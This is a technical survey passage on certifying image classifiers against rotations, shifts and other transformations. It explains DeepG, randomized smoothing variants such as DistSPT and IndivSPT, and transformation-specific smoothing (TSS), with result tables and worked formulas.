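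Reducing the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.01 takes a tenth of a second and raises the certified share by 42 percentage points. The last row takes nearly forty times as long as the second and adds less than two points. Nearly all of the remaining distance of 0.005 comes from the bend of the curves, which better sampling can't remove. Cohen and colleagues later tested a faster version of the method and found no major improvement beyond ten samples per pixel for rotations on MNIST.

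### From pixel lines to a certificate

DeepG passes its linear bounds to the verifier DeepPoly, which keeps one lower and one upper linear bound for every neuron. Singh and colleagues limited DeepPoly to one of each because the number of constraints could otherwise grow very quickly as the analysis moves through the layers. DeepG also produces one lower and one upper bound per pixel, so DeepPoly can treat the pixels as a first layer whose inputs are the transformation parameters.

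Take a neuron that subtracts pixel B from pixel A. Suppose A is the pixel from the example, with the lower line 0.97 − 0.9φ, and B has the upper line 0.75 − 0.8φ. The lower bound on the difference uses the lower line of A and the upper line of B:

(0.97 − 0.9φ) − (0.75 − 0.8φ) = 0.22 − 0.1φ

This is at least 0.14 between 0 and π/4, so the neuron is always active and its ReLU changes nothing. With fixed bounds taken from the same lines, A is at least 0.26 and B is at most 0.75, which gives a lower bound of −0.49. The verifier would then have to allow for the ReLU being active or inactive.

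DeepPoly then bounds the margin between the classes in the usual way. With several parameters, this linear bound reaches its minimum over a box at one of the corners.

DeepG can also prove that a network fails. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues, 2020) uses it to look for boxes of transformation parameters in which the network gives the same wrong answer everywhere. The method starts with a box around known failures and shrinks it until the proof succeeds, which took about 20 minutes on a CIFAR-10 network.

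Like the earlier methods, DeepG fails when the range of parameters is wide. A single pair of lines fits the brightness curves badly, the linear relaxations of the ReLUs become loose, and Mohapatra and colleagues' theorem about blended images still applies. Balunović and colleagues therefore split the range into equal pieces and run both the pixel calculation and the verifier on each.

### How many images DeepG certifies

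Balunović and colleagues drew 100 random test images from each of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. They discarded the images that the network misclassified before any transformation, so the percentages below are shares of the rest. The network for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST had three layers and 9,618 neurons, and the one for CIFAR-10 had four layers and 45,216 neurons.

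For each experiment, they trained a network on images with the same kind of transformation and on images with adversarial pixel noise, which makes certification easier. They also tried 100 random transformations on every image to look for failures. For comparison, they extended the interval method of Singh and colleagues to the other transformations and ran it on the same pieces of the parameter range as DeepG, with roughly the same computing time.

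| Transformation, up to the stated amount either way | Clean accuracy | Random trials found a failure | Certified with intervals | Certified with DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MNIST** | | | | |
| Rotation 30° | 99.1% | 0% | 7.1% | 87.8% |
| Shift 2 pixels, both directions | 99.1% | 1.0% | 0% | 77.0% |
| Scaling 5%, rotation 5°, contrast 5%, brightness 0.01 | 99.3% | 0% | 0% | 34.0% |
| Shear 2%, rotation 2°, scaling 2%, contrast 2%, brightness 0.001 | 99.2% | 0% | 1.0% | 72.0% |
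| **Fashion-MNIST** | | | | |
| Scaling 20% | 91.4% | 11.2% | 19.1% | 70.8% |
| Rotation 10°, contrast 2%, brightness 0.01 | 87.7% | 3.6% | 0% | 71.4% |
| Scaling 3%, rotation 3°, shear 2% | 87.2% | 3.5% | 3.5% | 56.6% |
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | |
| Rotation 10° | 71.2% | 10.8% | 28.4% | 87.8% |
| Rotation 2°, shear 2% | 68.5% | 5.6% | 0% | 54.2% |
| Scaling 1%, rotation 1°, contrast 1%, brightness 0.001 | 73.2% | 3.8% | 0% | 54.4% |

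Each row covers at most 100 images, so a difference of a few points means little, but the gaps between the two methods are far larger. Intervals certify almost nothing once a transformation has two or more parameters. The paper's NeurIPS area chair wrote that it appeared to be the first that could verify non-trivial combinations of such transformations.

For rotation on CIFAR-10, DeepG certified 87.8% of the images and random trials broke 10.8%, which leaves one image undecided. The combined transformations leave far more images undecided, even over small ranges. For rotations of up to 2 degrees with shears of up to 2%, the undecided share is 40%.

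Part of that share is due to DeepPoly and not to the pixel lines. Batten and colleagues repeated this experiment with the same type of linear pixel bounds but a tighter verifier, which treats each ReLU as a choice between two exact cases where DeepPoly uses a linear relaxation. They also restricted the verifier to possible pixel values. These changes raised the certified share from 54.2% to 65.0%, and from 87.8% to 90.8% on MNIST rotations.

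The comparison with intervals somewhat favors DeepG, because the two methods differ in two ways. DeepG's bounds vary linearly with the parameters, and they cover the calculation as a whole. To separate these effects, Balunović and colleagues built a stronger baseline called Polyhedra, which uses linear bounds like those of DeepPoly but applies them to each addition and multiplication in turn.

| Transformation | Intervals | Polyhedra, step by step | DeepG |
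|---|---|---|---|
| Shift up to 0.25 pixels | 0% | 14% | 90% |
| Scaling up to 4% | 0% | 23% | 75% |
| Shear up to 10% | 0% | 12% | 38% |

Linear bounds alone raise the share of images certified from 0% to between 12% and 23%, but most of DeepG's advantage comes from bounding the whole calculation at once.

### The price of cutting the range

The NeurIPS reviewer who proposed the cut at π/8 also thought DeepG seemed extremely compute-intensive, because it solves a linear program and runs a branch-and-bound search for every pixel in every piece of the range. DeepG needs two lines for each brightness value of a CIFAR-10 image, so one piece requires 6,144 linear programs and 6,144 searches.

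In their reply, which NeurIPS published, Balunović and colleagues explained that computing the pixel bounds takes much less time than verifying the network. The bound calculations are independent and can run in parallel, and they typically take a few seconds for one image and one piece. DeepPoly then needs about 50 seconds for a network of moderate size. DeepG also puts so much computation into each line because a few extra seconds on the pixel bounds can save a run of the verifier.

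Dividing the range into smaller pieces lets DeepG certify more images but takes longer. In the version that Balunović and colleagues first submitted, DeepG certified 51.5% of images for the CIFAR-10 rotations. With twice as many pieces it certified 72%, one image short of the 73% that survived random trials. Cohen and colleagues reran DeepG on 100 MNIST images, 98 of which the network classified correctly, for rotations of up to 30 degrees. It certified 86 images with pieces of 6 degrees, taking 48 seconds per image, and all 98 with pieces of 1 degree, taking 211 seconds per image. On CIFAR-10, rotations of up to 10 degrees in pieces of 1 degree took 40 minutes per image. These times are longer than in the original experiments, partly because Cohen and colleagues used a slower processor.

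Verification time rises steeply with the number of parameters, because cutting the range of each of d parameters into s parts produces s^d boxes. In the MNIST experiment with five parameters, halving every range gives 32 boxes, which would take 27 minutes per image at 50 seconds per box. Cutting every range into four gives 1,024 boxes and would take more than 14 hours. Balunović and colleagues describe finer cuts as prohibitive unless there are few parameters, which helps explain why so many images remain undecided in the combined experiments.

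The same reviewer suggested reducing computation by starting with rough pixel bounds, running the verifier, and splitting only the pieces on which it fails. Balunović and colleagues had considered this. They replied that every new split requires another run of the verifier, which is the most computationally demanding step, and that they had not found a rule for choosing splits that did noticeably better than equal pieces.

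### Larger networks

Balunović and colleagues also tested two residual networks, a common design for image classifiers in which some connections skip layers. They used a Tesla V100 graphics processor to certify rotations of CIFAR-10 images by up to 2 degrees.

| Network | Neurons | Clean accuracy | Certified with intervals | Certified with DeepG | Verifier time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
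| ResNet-Tiny | 312,000 | 83.8% | 1.3% | 91.1% | 528 s |
| ResNet-18 | 558,000 | 40.2% | 77.8% | 82.2% | 1,652 s |

Computing the pixel bounds took 25 seconds on average for both networks, less than 5% of the verifier's time. DeepG is most useful on ResNet-Tiny, a fairly accurate network, where it raises the certification rate from almost zero to more than 90%. ResNet-18 has similar figures but is a much weaker classifier. It misclassifies most images even before rotation, so only about a third of all test images are certified. Intervals do nearly as well as DeepG on ResNet-18 because it was trained with DiffAI, which optimizes the network for interval bounds.

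Computing the pixel bounds for an ImageNet photograph takes about two minutes. But Balunović and colleagues reported that every verifier available in 2019 lost too much precision in a full-sized ImageNet network to prove anything useful from those bounds.

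## 2020: randomized smoothing over angles and shifts

Randomized smoothing could already certify full-sized ImageNet networks, but only against pixel noise. Fischer and colleagues extended smoothing to rotations and shifts by adding Gaussian noise to the transformation parameter instead of the pixels. Their smoothed classifier rotates an image by many random angles, runs the base classifier on each copy and returns the most common answer.

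### A radius measured in degrees

Write R(X, β) for the image X after a transformation with parameter β. The theorem that Fischer and colleagues prove applies to transformations that compose, which means that two in a row give the same image as one with the sum of the parameters:

R(R(X, γ), β) = R(X, γ + β)

Draw β from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Suppose the base classifier f returns class A on R(X, β) with probability at least p_A, and any other class with probability at most p_B. Then the smoothed classifier g returns A on R(X, γ) for every γ smaller than

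r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

This is the formula for pixel noise, except that σ and the radius are now angles or distances. With σ = 30 degrees, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 15 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 38 degrees.

To see why, suppose an attacker has rotated X by γ. If rotations compose, the random copies that g makes of the attacked image are single rotations of X, by angles centred on γ instead of 0. For a given γ, g's output therefore depends only on which class f returns at each angle. In the worst case, as with pixel noise, f returns A at every angle below some threshold and another class above it. In the example the threshold is 38.4 degrees, because a normal variable with a standard deviation of 30 falls below 38.4 with probability 0.9. Rotating the image by 38.4 degrees centres the distribution on the threshold and lowers the probability of A to one half, so A keeps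 its majority under any smaller rotation.

For shifts, γ has a horizontal and a vertical part, and the radius limits the length of the combined shift. Covering every shift of up to one pixel in both directions therefore requires a radius of √2, or about 1.41 pixels. Scaling also fits the theorem, because scaling factors multiply and so their logarithms add. A rotation combined with a shift doesn't fit, because adding the parameters gives the wrong image. For example, if an object moves right from the centre and the image then makes a quarter turn anticlockwise, the object ends up above the centre. DeepG can also handle transformations whose parameters don't add.

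### Why interpolated rotations break the proof

Two rotations of the plane equal one rotation by the total angle, but this is not exactly true for a digital image because the program interpolates after each rotation. Li, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *TSS*, show that two rotations of a photograph by 15 degrees give a slightly different image from one rotation by 30 degrees. The same happens with half-pixel shifts. Shifting a row of pixels with brightness 0, 1, 0, 0 to the right by half a pixel gives 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0, and a second such shift gives 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25. A single shift by one pixel gives 0, 0, 1, 0. The *interpolation error* is the difference between the two results, here (0, 0.25, −0.5, 0.25), a vector of length 0.61.

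The proof fails because it treats the copies of the attacked image as single rotations of X, but the program has interpolated those copies twice. The votes on single rotations of X do not determine how f classifies them. A network that is sensitive to slight blurring could return A whenever X is rotated once and another class whenever it is rotated twice.

The first method Fischer and colleagues tried, BaseSPT (SPT stands for smoothing with parameterized transformations), ignores the problem. It needs no special training and works well as a practical defence. They tested it on 1,000 images per dataset, attacking each image three times. For each attack, they tried 100 random parameters and kept the one that was worst for the base classifier.

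| Dataset | Attack, up to | Base classifier, clean images | Base classifier, attacked | BaseSPT, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30° | 99% | 73% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | 30° | 91% | 26% | 85% |
| ImageNet | 30° | 76% | 56% | 76% |
| MNIST | 4 pixels | 99% | 3% | 53% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 pixels | 91% | 44% | 79% |
| ImageNet | 20 pixels | 76% | 65% | 75% |

BaseSPT classified 1,000 transformed copies of each image, which took about one second on the small images and five to seven seconds on ImageNet. The last column may be too favourable, because an attacker targeting the smoothed classifier would choose other parameters.

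A further experiment shows that the radius from the theorem is not a certificate here. Fischer and colleagues computed the radius for 30 images per dataset and then tried random rotations within it. On CIFAR-10, where the median radius was 19 degrees, the class changed for 14 of the 30 images, compared with one on ImageNet and none on MNIST. They then retrained the networks with a circular mask that blacks out the corners of the image, and 10 of the CIFAR-10 images still failed. All the failures disappeared when they replaced each double rotation with the equivalent single one, which requires knowing the attacker's angle.

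### Absorbing the error with pixel noise

The fix adds ordinary smoothing against pixel noise as an inner layer. Suppose the interpolation error has length at most E, and no pixel change of length up to E alters the prediction of the inner classifier, which votes on each rotated copy. The inner classifier then gives an image rotated twice the same label as the image rotated once by the total angle. Its predictions are therefore the same as if rotations composed exactly, so the theorem holds again.

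A bound that holds for every random angle β would be hard to compute and very loose, so Fischer and colleagues accept a small probability ρ that the error exceeds E. In the worst case every such copy changes its vote, so they subtract ρ from p_A and add it to p_B:

r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A − ρ) − Φ⁻¹(p_B + ρ))

With ρ = 0.05, the radius in the example becomes 15 × (1.04 + 1.04), or about 31 degrees, down from 38. The paper's experiments use ρ = 0.001, which would reduce the radius by only 0.2 degrees.

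The inner layer reduces accuracy much more. On MNIST, Fischer and colleagues use E = 0.45 and pixel noise with a standard deviation of 0.25. With these values, the radius formula for pixel noise guarantees that interpolation error cannot change a rotated image's vote only if the base classifier assigns at least 96.4% of that image's noisy copies to the same class. For ImageNet, with E = 1.2 and noise of 0.5, the required share is 99.2%. The base classifier must therefore be very stable under heavy noise, and training for that lowers its accuracy.

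The two layers also multiply the computation. For one MNIST image, the procedure draws 200 random angles and classifies 10,000 noisy copies at each, a total of two million runs of the network. This computation keeps the number of angles small, which limits the radius. Even if all 200 votes agree, the procedure can establish only that p_A is above about 0.97, which gives a radius of 57.2 degrees at σ = 30. The median certified radius on MNIST was equal to that maximum.

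None of this works unless E is small, so Fischer and colleagues process every image before classifying it. They black out everything outside a central circle, or a central rectangle for shifts, because a rotation pushes the corners out of the frame and turning the image back does not restore them. They also blur the image, which removes the fine detail where most of the interpolation error lies. The largest errors they observed for rotations were:

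| Processing | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither mask nor blur | 2.51 | 18.17 | 75.69 |
| Mask only | 2.47 | 2.66 | 9.25 |
| Blur only | 0.36 | 6.08 | 70.66 |
| Mask and blur | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.91 |

The mask makes no difference on blurred MNIST digits, whose corners are already black, but on ImageNet it reduces the error by a factor of almost 80. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Fischer and colleagues remarked that it seemed to need many tricks, and these numbers support that. This kind of certificate applies to a classifier that receives only the blurred middle of each picture.

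### Clean test images and received images

How to find E depends on the kind of guarantee a developer wants. The developer can certify each clean test image over a range of angles and report the share that pass, which Fischer and colleagues call a *distributional guarantee*. If 85% of a large test set passes at 30 degrees, about 85% of new images from the same source should get the right answer at every angle up to 30 degrees, but the developer does not learn which ones.

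A deployed classifier receives an image X′ that someone may already have rotated, and has no access to the original X. An *individual guarantee* is a proof that the classifier gives X′ the same label it would have given X.

With pixel noise, the same certificate provides both. If X′ lies within a distance r of X, then X lies within r of X′, so a certificate for all images within r of X′ covers the original. This fails with interpolated rotations because a certificate computed from X′ covers the rotations of X′, and X is usually not one of them. In the row of pixels above, moving the white pixel half a step to the right and then half a step back gives 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 instead of the original 0, 1, 0.

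Earlier deterministic methods for interpolated rotations, including DeepG, therefore give only the distributional guarantee. They must start from the clean original. When run on a received image, they can prove that further rotations will not change the classifier's prediction, but a rotation applied before the image was received may already have changed it.

Smoothing can avoid this problem if a bound E for the unknown original is available. The inner classifier then votes on random rotations of X′ as it would on single rotations of X with angles centred on the attacker's γ, except with probability ρ. The theorem can therefore be applied in reverse, from γ back to 0. If the radius computed from X′ is at least as large as the attacker's rotation, the answer on X must be the same.

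### DistSPT: estimating the error from a sample

DistSPT has two variants, which use sampling to estimate either a single E for a whole dataset or a separate E for each clean test image.

For the dataset variant, Fischer and colleagues draw training images and random angles β, and bound the interpolation error for each pair over every angle γ the attacker could choose. They use interval bounds on the pixels, which they tighten by splitting the attacker's range into pieces. The calculation also includes the error from rounding brightness to 256 levels. They set E slightly above the errors they find and test it on 1,000 images with 8,000 random angles each. An image passes if the test confirms that the error stays within E for at least 99.9% of the random angles.

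The following results are for rotations with σ = 30 degrees. The third column gives a lower bound on the share of images for which E holds, and the last four give certified accuracy.

| Dataset | E | Images within E | Base classifier, clean | 0° | 10° | 20° | 30° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.45 | 99% | 98% | 89% | 88% | 87% | 85% |
| CIFAR-10, 50 angles | 0.55 | 99% | 56% | 31% | 28% | 25% | 19% |
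| CIFAR-10, 200 angles | 0.55 | 99% | 56% | 32% | 30% | 28% | 25% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 1.20 | 97% | 78% | 74% | 72% | 68% | 61% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 1.35 | 99% | 78% | 64% | 62% | 56% | 50% |
| ImageNet | 0.95 | 75% | 38% | 30% | 24% | 18% | 12% |
| ImageNet | 1.20 | 97% | 38% | 23% | 19% | 13% | 9% |
| ImageNet | 1.35 | 99% | 38% | 16% | 12% | 8% | 6% |

On ImageNet and Restricted ImageNet, a ten-class version, the procedure draws 50 angles and 2,500 noisy copies at each, and takes about 100 seconds per photograph. An MNIST image takes 22 seconds. A CIFAR-10 image takes 90 seconds with 50 angles and almost six minutes with 200, at 15,000 noisy copies per angle. At 50 degrees, 75% of the MNIST images still pass.

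Each certificate has a confidence of 99%, so as many as one in a hundred may be wrong, ten times the rate that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter allowed for pixel noise. A certificate may also be wrong if E does not hold for the original image. A smaller E makes the inner layer's task easier and raises the certified share, but leaves more images without a valid bound. The 12% for ImageNet at 30 degrees uses a bound confirmed for only three quarters of the images, and the figure is 6% with a bound confirmed for 99%.

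On Restricted ImageNet, half of all test images pass at 30 degrees with the stricter bound, compared with 6% on the full dataset. The photographs are equally large in both, so image size does not explain the difference. Fischer and colleagues conclude that the limit is the base classifier's robustness to pixel noise, which is harder to achieve with a thousand classes than with ten. Accuracy is also low on CIFAR-10, where the base classifier has a clean accuracy of 56% and the smoothed classifier gets only about a third of the unrotated images right.

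Bicubic interpolation, a smoother alternative to bilinear, makes the errors larger. To cover 99% of images, E has to rise from 0.55 to 1.10 on CIFAR-10 and to 2.50 on ImageNet, which is too large for the inner layer. On MNIST it rises only to 0.5, and the method works almost as well as before.

The dataset variant can also issue certificates for received images. In a test on 100 MNIST images that an attacker had rotated by up to 30 degrees, it certified 91 as having the same class as the original, and that class was correct. But a NeurIPS reviewer of Fischer and colleagues' paper pointed out that the guarantee has to hold over an unknown data distribution. If photographs in deployment have sharper detail than the training images, E may be too small for them.

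The variant with a separate E for each test image needs the clean original, like DeepG, and gives only the distributional guarantee, but its bounds are tighter, with an average E of 0.34 on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. It certifies 90% of MNIST images at 30 degrees and 82% at 50 degrees, in about 74 seconds per image. On CIFAR-10, it certifies 37% of images at 10 degrees, in 144 seconds per image.

DeepG certified 87% of all test images for the same MNIST rotations and 62.5% for CIFAR-10 at 10 degrees. Smoothing is thus slightly ahead on MNIST and far behind on CIFAR-10, although the networks differ. DeepG also does better on shifts. It certified 76% of MNIST images for shifts of up to two pixels in both directions, while the dataset variant of DistSPT certified 49% at a radius of 1.41 pixels, which covers only one pixel in both directions. The image processing does not explain DeepG's lead on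 CIFAR-10. When Fischer and colleagues added the circular mask to DeepG, the number of images it certified out of 100 fell from 65 to 32.

### Does the ImageNet result cover every angle?

Li and colleagues treat interpolation differently, using pixel noise to cover the gaps between closely spaced angles. They object that DistSPT certifies ImageNet classifiers only against random attacks. They aim to certify against an attacker who may choose any angle in the range.

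Fischer and colleagues acknowledge that their ImageNet certificate formally covers only random attacks, such as trying ten random angles and keeping the worst. Bounding the error over every attack angle was too slow for large photographs, so they drew ten random attack angles and took the largest error among them. The 50% result at 30 degrees on Restricted ImageNet has the same limitation because it uses the same error bounds. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 results do not, because their interval bounds cover the whole range of angles.

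It is less clear how much the shortcut matters in practice. Fischer and colleagues report that the full calculation gives similar values and that anyone with enough computing power could run it. Li and colleagues consider the interval bounds too loose and too slow for ImageNet. The results also give a reason for caution about sampled maximums. The largest error in the first ImageNet sample was 0.91, yet when Fischer and colleagues tested a bound of 0.95 with many more random angles per image, they could confirm it for only 75% of the images. An attacker who searches for the angle with the largest error might also find larger errors than those found in ten random trials.

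Li and Weber also found a bug in the DistSPT code, and Fischer and colleagues issued corrected results. The corrected paper's introduction still gives 73% for Restricted ImageNet at 30 degrees, but its results table has 61% and 50%.

### IndivSPT: working back to the original image

IndivSPT computes E from the received image alone, so its individual guarantee does not depend on a sample of other images. It first finds every original image that could have produced X′ by a rotation within the allowed range, then bounds the interpolation error over all of them.

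The result is an interval for each pixel of the original. Suppose a pixel of X′ has brightness q, and the pixel P of the original had weight w in the bilinear average that produced it. The other three pixels in the average have a total weight of 1 − w and an unknown brightness between 0 and 1. The brightness of P must therefore lie between

1 − (1 − q)/w and q/w

With q = 0.9 and w = 0.37, the lower limit is 0.73. The upper limit is above 1 and adds nothing. These numbers are close to those in an example from Fischer and colleagues, who find that one pixel of a digit had a brightness of at least 0.73 before the digit was rotated by between 23 and 26 degrees.

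The attacker's angle is unknown, so the exact weight w is too. IndivSPT encloses all possible source points in a small box and computes the limits at the corner farthest from P, where w is smallest and the limits are widest. If the box extends over several interpolation cells, it does this in each cell and takes an interval that covers all the results. Several pixels of X′ may depend on P, and P must satisfy the limits from all of them, so IndivSPT intersects their intervals.

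It then repeats the calculation, using the intervals it has just found for the neighbouring pixels instead of the full range from 0 to 1. Fischer and colleagues do this ten times, although most of the improvement comes in the first few rounds. They also divide the attacker's range into small pieces and invert each separately. The limits for a piece often contradict each other, which proves that the attacker's angle was not in that piece, so the search can drop it.

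To bound the interpolation error, IndivSPT compares X′ rotated by β with every possible original rotated by β + γ. The inversion does not depend on β, so the program runs it once per image and reuses the result for all 500 random angles in the test of E.

On MNIST, Fischer and colleagues attacked each of 1,000 images three times with rotations of up to 10 degrees. The smoothed classifier was correct on 82% of the attacked images, and IndivSPT proved for 81% that the answer was the same as on the original. Bounding the error took 0.26 seconds per image, and smoothing took 25 seconds. Without the blur, the certified share dropped to 11%. For shifts of up to one pixel, tested on 100 images, the classifier was correct on 75% and IndivSPT certified 59%. Bounding the error took longer for shifts, at 14 seconds, because fewer of the possible shifts led to contradictions.

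The inversion fails on photographs such as those in ImageNet, where it gives values of E around 40, while the inner layer can handle at most about 2. One reason, according to the formula for the limits, may be that a medium-grey pixel (q = 0.5) puts no limit on P unless w is more than one half, whereas the nearly black and nearly white pixels of an MNIST digit give useful limits at much smaller weights. People can still easily recognize the reconstructed photographs, and Fischer and colleagues take this as a sign that a better inversion could make the method work on photographs.

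## 2020 to 2021: transformation-specific smoothing and certificates on ImageNet

Fischer and colleagues had to bound the interpolation error for every combination of the attacker's angle and a random angle, which was too slow for large photographs. TSS (transformation-specific smoothing), which Li and colleagues posted in 2020 and published in 2021, certifies rotations without rotating an image twice. It divides transformations into two groups, according to whether applying two in a row is equivalent to applying a single one, and uses a different kind of random noise for each.

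### Transformations that combine exactly

Write R(X, α) again for the image X after a transformation with parameter α. Li and colleagues call a transformation *resolvable* if applying it twice always gives the same image as applying it once with some other parameter κ(α, β):

R(R(X, α), β) = R(X, κ(α, β))

For each α, κ must also be a smooth, one-to-one function of β. The theorem of Fischer and colleagues covers the simplest case, in which κ(α, β) = α + β. Gaussian blur is an example if the parameter is the squared radius of the blur. Blurring an image with parameter 4 and then 5 is the same as blurring it once with parameter 9.

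A change of brightness and contrast is resolvable, but its parameters don't all add. TSS adds b to every pixel and then multiplies the result by eᵏ. Two such changes in a row equal one change with contrast k₁ + k₂ and brightness b₁ + b₂·e^(−k₁), because the first change has already scaled the image by e^(k₁) when b₂ is added.

### How far an attack can shift the vote

To certify transformations like this one, Li and colleagues prove a condition that applies to any resolvable transformation and any noise distribution. The smoothed classifier draws a random parameter ε with probability density f₀ and runs the base classifier on R(X, ε). If an attacker has already transformed X with parameter α, the base classifier receives R(X, κ(α, ε)) instead. This is still a single transformation of X, but its parameter follows a different density, f₁. Certification depends on how much the vote can change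 when f₁ replaces f₀.

The answer comes from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a result about the best way to tell two probability distributions apart. Suppose the base classifier returns class A with probability at least p_A under f₀. In the worst case, it returns A at the parameters that the attack makes relatively rare, which are those with the lowest ratio f₁/f₀. Take the parameters with the lowest ratios until their total probability under f₀ reaches p_A, and let ξ(p_A) be the probability of the same set under f₁. After the attack, class A still has a probability of at least ξ(p_A). By the same argument, any class with probability at most p_B before the attack has at most 1 − ξ(1 − p_B) after it. The answer therefore stays the same if

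ξ(p_A) + ξ(1 − p_B) > 1

For example, suppose the parameters add, the noise is uniform between −5 and 5, and the attack has size 1. The random parameters then lie between −4 and 6. In the worst case, the base classifier returns A everywhere between −5 and −4, so A loses that tenth of the original probability. With p_A = 0.9, the other 0.8 lies where the two densities are equal, so ξ(0.9) = 0.8. With p_B = 0.1, the second term is also 0.8, and the sum of 1.6 satisfies the condition. The sum falls to 1 when the attack has size 4, so the certificate covers every attack smaller than 4.

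For additive parameters with Gaussian noise, the condition reduces to the radius that Fischer and colleagues use. It also allows a separate noise level for each parameter:

√( (α₁/σ₁)² + (α₂/σ₂)² + … ) < ½ · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Other noise distributions give different radii. The values below come from Li and colleagues' formulas for a single additive parameter, with every distribution scaled to a standard deviation of 1 and p_B = 1 − p_A.

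| Noise | Radius at p_A = 0.9 | Radius at p_A = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.39 | 1.70 |
| Gaussian | 1.28 | 2.33 |
| Laplace (sharper peak, heavier tails) | 1.14 | 2.77 |
| Exponential (positive values only) | 1.61 | 3.91 |

The comparison assumes that the base classifier reaches the same p_A under all four, which may not be true. Exponential noise gives the largest radius but works only for parameters that can't be negative. It suits blur, and it had the highest average certified radius in blur experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Shifts can go in either direction, so TSS uses Gaussian noise for them.

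### Shifts on ImageNet and the limit set by sampling

For translations, TSS draws random horizontal and vertical distances and rounds each to a whole number of pixels, so it needs no interpolation. It fills the gap at the edge with a mirror image of the adjoining part of the picture (reflection padding).

Li and colleagues certified shifts of up to 100 pixels in any direction on 500 ImageNet photographs, each 224 pixels square. They tried three noise levels, with 100,000 random shifts per photograph and an error level of 0.001. As with pixel noise, the number of samples limits the radius. If all 100,000 shifted copies get the same label, the largest p_A that the procedure can prove satisfies

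p_A^100,000 = 0.001

which is 0.99993. With p_B = 1 − p_A, the radius is σ · Φ⁻¹(0.99993), or about 3.81σ.

| Noise σ (pixels) | Largest provable radius (pixels) | Certified accuracy at 100 pixels | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 76 | 0.0% | 70.0% |
| 30 | 114 | 50.0% | 72.6% |
| 40 | 152 | 55.4% | 70.0% |

No photograph can be certified at σ = 20, however stable the classifier is on it, so the certified accuracy of 0.0% reflects the number of samples and not a weakness of the network. Taking more samples would help very little, because the radius grows slowly with the number of samples. Reaching 100 pixels at σ = 20 would require proof that p_A exceeds 0.9999997, which takes more than 20 million samples.

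At σ = 30, a radius of 100 pixels requires a p_A of at least 0.99957, so the base classifier may mislabel only about 23 of the 100,000 copies. At σ = 40 it may mislabel about 540, which explains why certified accuracy is higher even though clean accuracy is slightly lower. Li and colleagues also tested larger radii at σ = 30 and certified 49.4% of the photographs at 105 pixels and 46.8% at 110. At 110 pixels the procedure allows at most two mislabelled copies, so the network must have labelled at least 99,998 of the 100,000 copies correctly for nearly half of the photographs.

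Smoothing needs more than three times as many runs of the network here as the exhaustive method of Pei and colleagues, which would check each of the roughly 31,400 whole-pixel shifts within a radius of 100 pixels. But the exhaustive method cannot give a certificate if even one shift is misclassified, whereas a smoothed classifier can tolerate a few errors because it predicts by majority vote.

The shift certificates assume that successive shifts add exactly, which is true only if the pixels that leave on one side come back in on the other. Li and colleagues state that shifts with reflection padding also add exactly. This fails for a row of four pixels with brightness 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Moving the row one pixel to the right pushes the 0.4 out of the frame, and moving it back fills the gap with a reflected value instead of the 0.4. A shift of 100 pixels pushes almost half of a 224-pixel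 photograph out of the frame, so the figures for shifts are less reliable than the theorem implies. Exhaustive testing doesn't depend on this assumption.

### Covering a range of angles with certified copies

Rotation and scaling are not resolvable, because of interpolation. Li and colleagues call them *differentially resolvable*, which means that some resolvable transformation can turn any transformed copy of an image into any other. The one they choose is the addition of a number to each pixel:

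R(X, α) = R(X, β) + δ, with δ = R(X, α) − R(X, β)

Such a δ always exists, so the definition rules out very little. The length of the vector δ matters more, because ordinary smoothing with pixel noise already protects a classifier against any change of limited length.

TSS therefore doesn't smooth over the angle, as Fischer and colleagues do. Its smoothed classifier for rotations never rotates anything. It adds Gaussian noise to the pixels of the image it receives and takes a vote. Rotations enter only when TSS computes the certificate, which takes three steps:

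1. Rotate the original image by N evenly spaced angles α₁, …, α_N that span the range.
2. Check that the smoothed classifier gives all N copies the same class as the original, and compute the certified radius for pixel noise around each copy.
3. Prove that the image rotated by any other angle in the range lies within that radius of at least one copy.

The rotated versions of an image form a curve in the space of all images. TSS places N balls along this curve, chosen so that the classifier's prediction can't change within any one ball, and proves that together the balls cover the whole curve.

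Let M be a proven upper limit on the distance from any point of the curve to the nearest copy. The classifier gives the same answer at every angle in the range if M is smaller than the smallest of the N radii:

M < (σ/2) · minᵢ ( Φ⁻¹(p_A,ᵢ) − Φ⁻¹(p_B,ᵢ) )

Li and colleagues call the distance that M bounds the interpolation error, but it differs from the interpolation error in Fischer and colleagues' work. It is the distance between two copies of the same original image, each rotated and interpolated only once. Because the calculation starts from the clean original, it gives only the distributional guarantee, as DeepG does.

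### Computing the bound M

Computing the distance on a grid of angles is not enough to establish M, because the distance could be larger between the grid points. TSS uses a Lipschitz constant to bound the distance between them, and two levels of sampling to reduce computation.

The first level consists of the N angles at which the smoothed classifier votes. Between each neighbouring pair, TSS places a second level of n much finer angles and measures how far the image at each of them is from the copies at the two ends. Let gᵢ(α) be the squared distance between R(X, α) and copy i, let h be the spacing of the fine angles, and let L be the fastest rate at which gᵢ can change. For every angle α between two neighbouring fine angles u and v,

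gᵢ(α) ≤ ½ · (gᵢ(u) + gᵢ(v)) + ½ · L · h

because gᵢ can't rise faster than L from either end. (The published algorithm uses L · h for the last term, which is looser but still valid.) TSS computes this limit for the copies at both ends and keeps the smaller one. M is the square root of the largest value it finds anywhere in the range.

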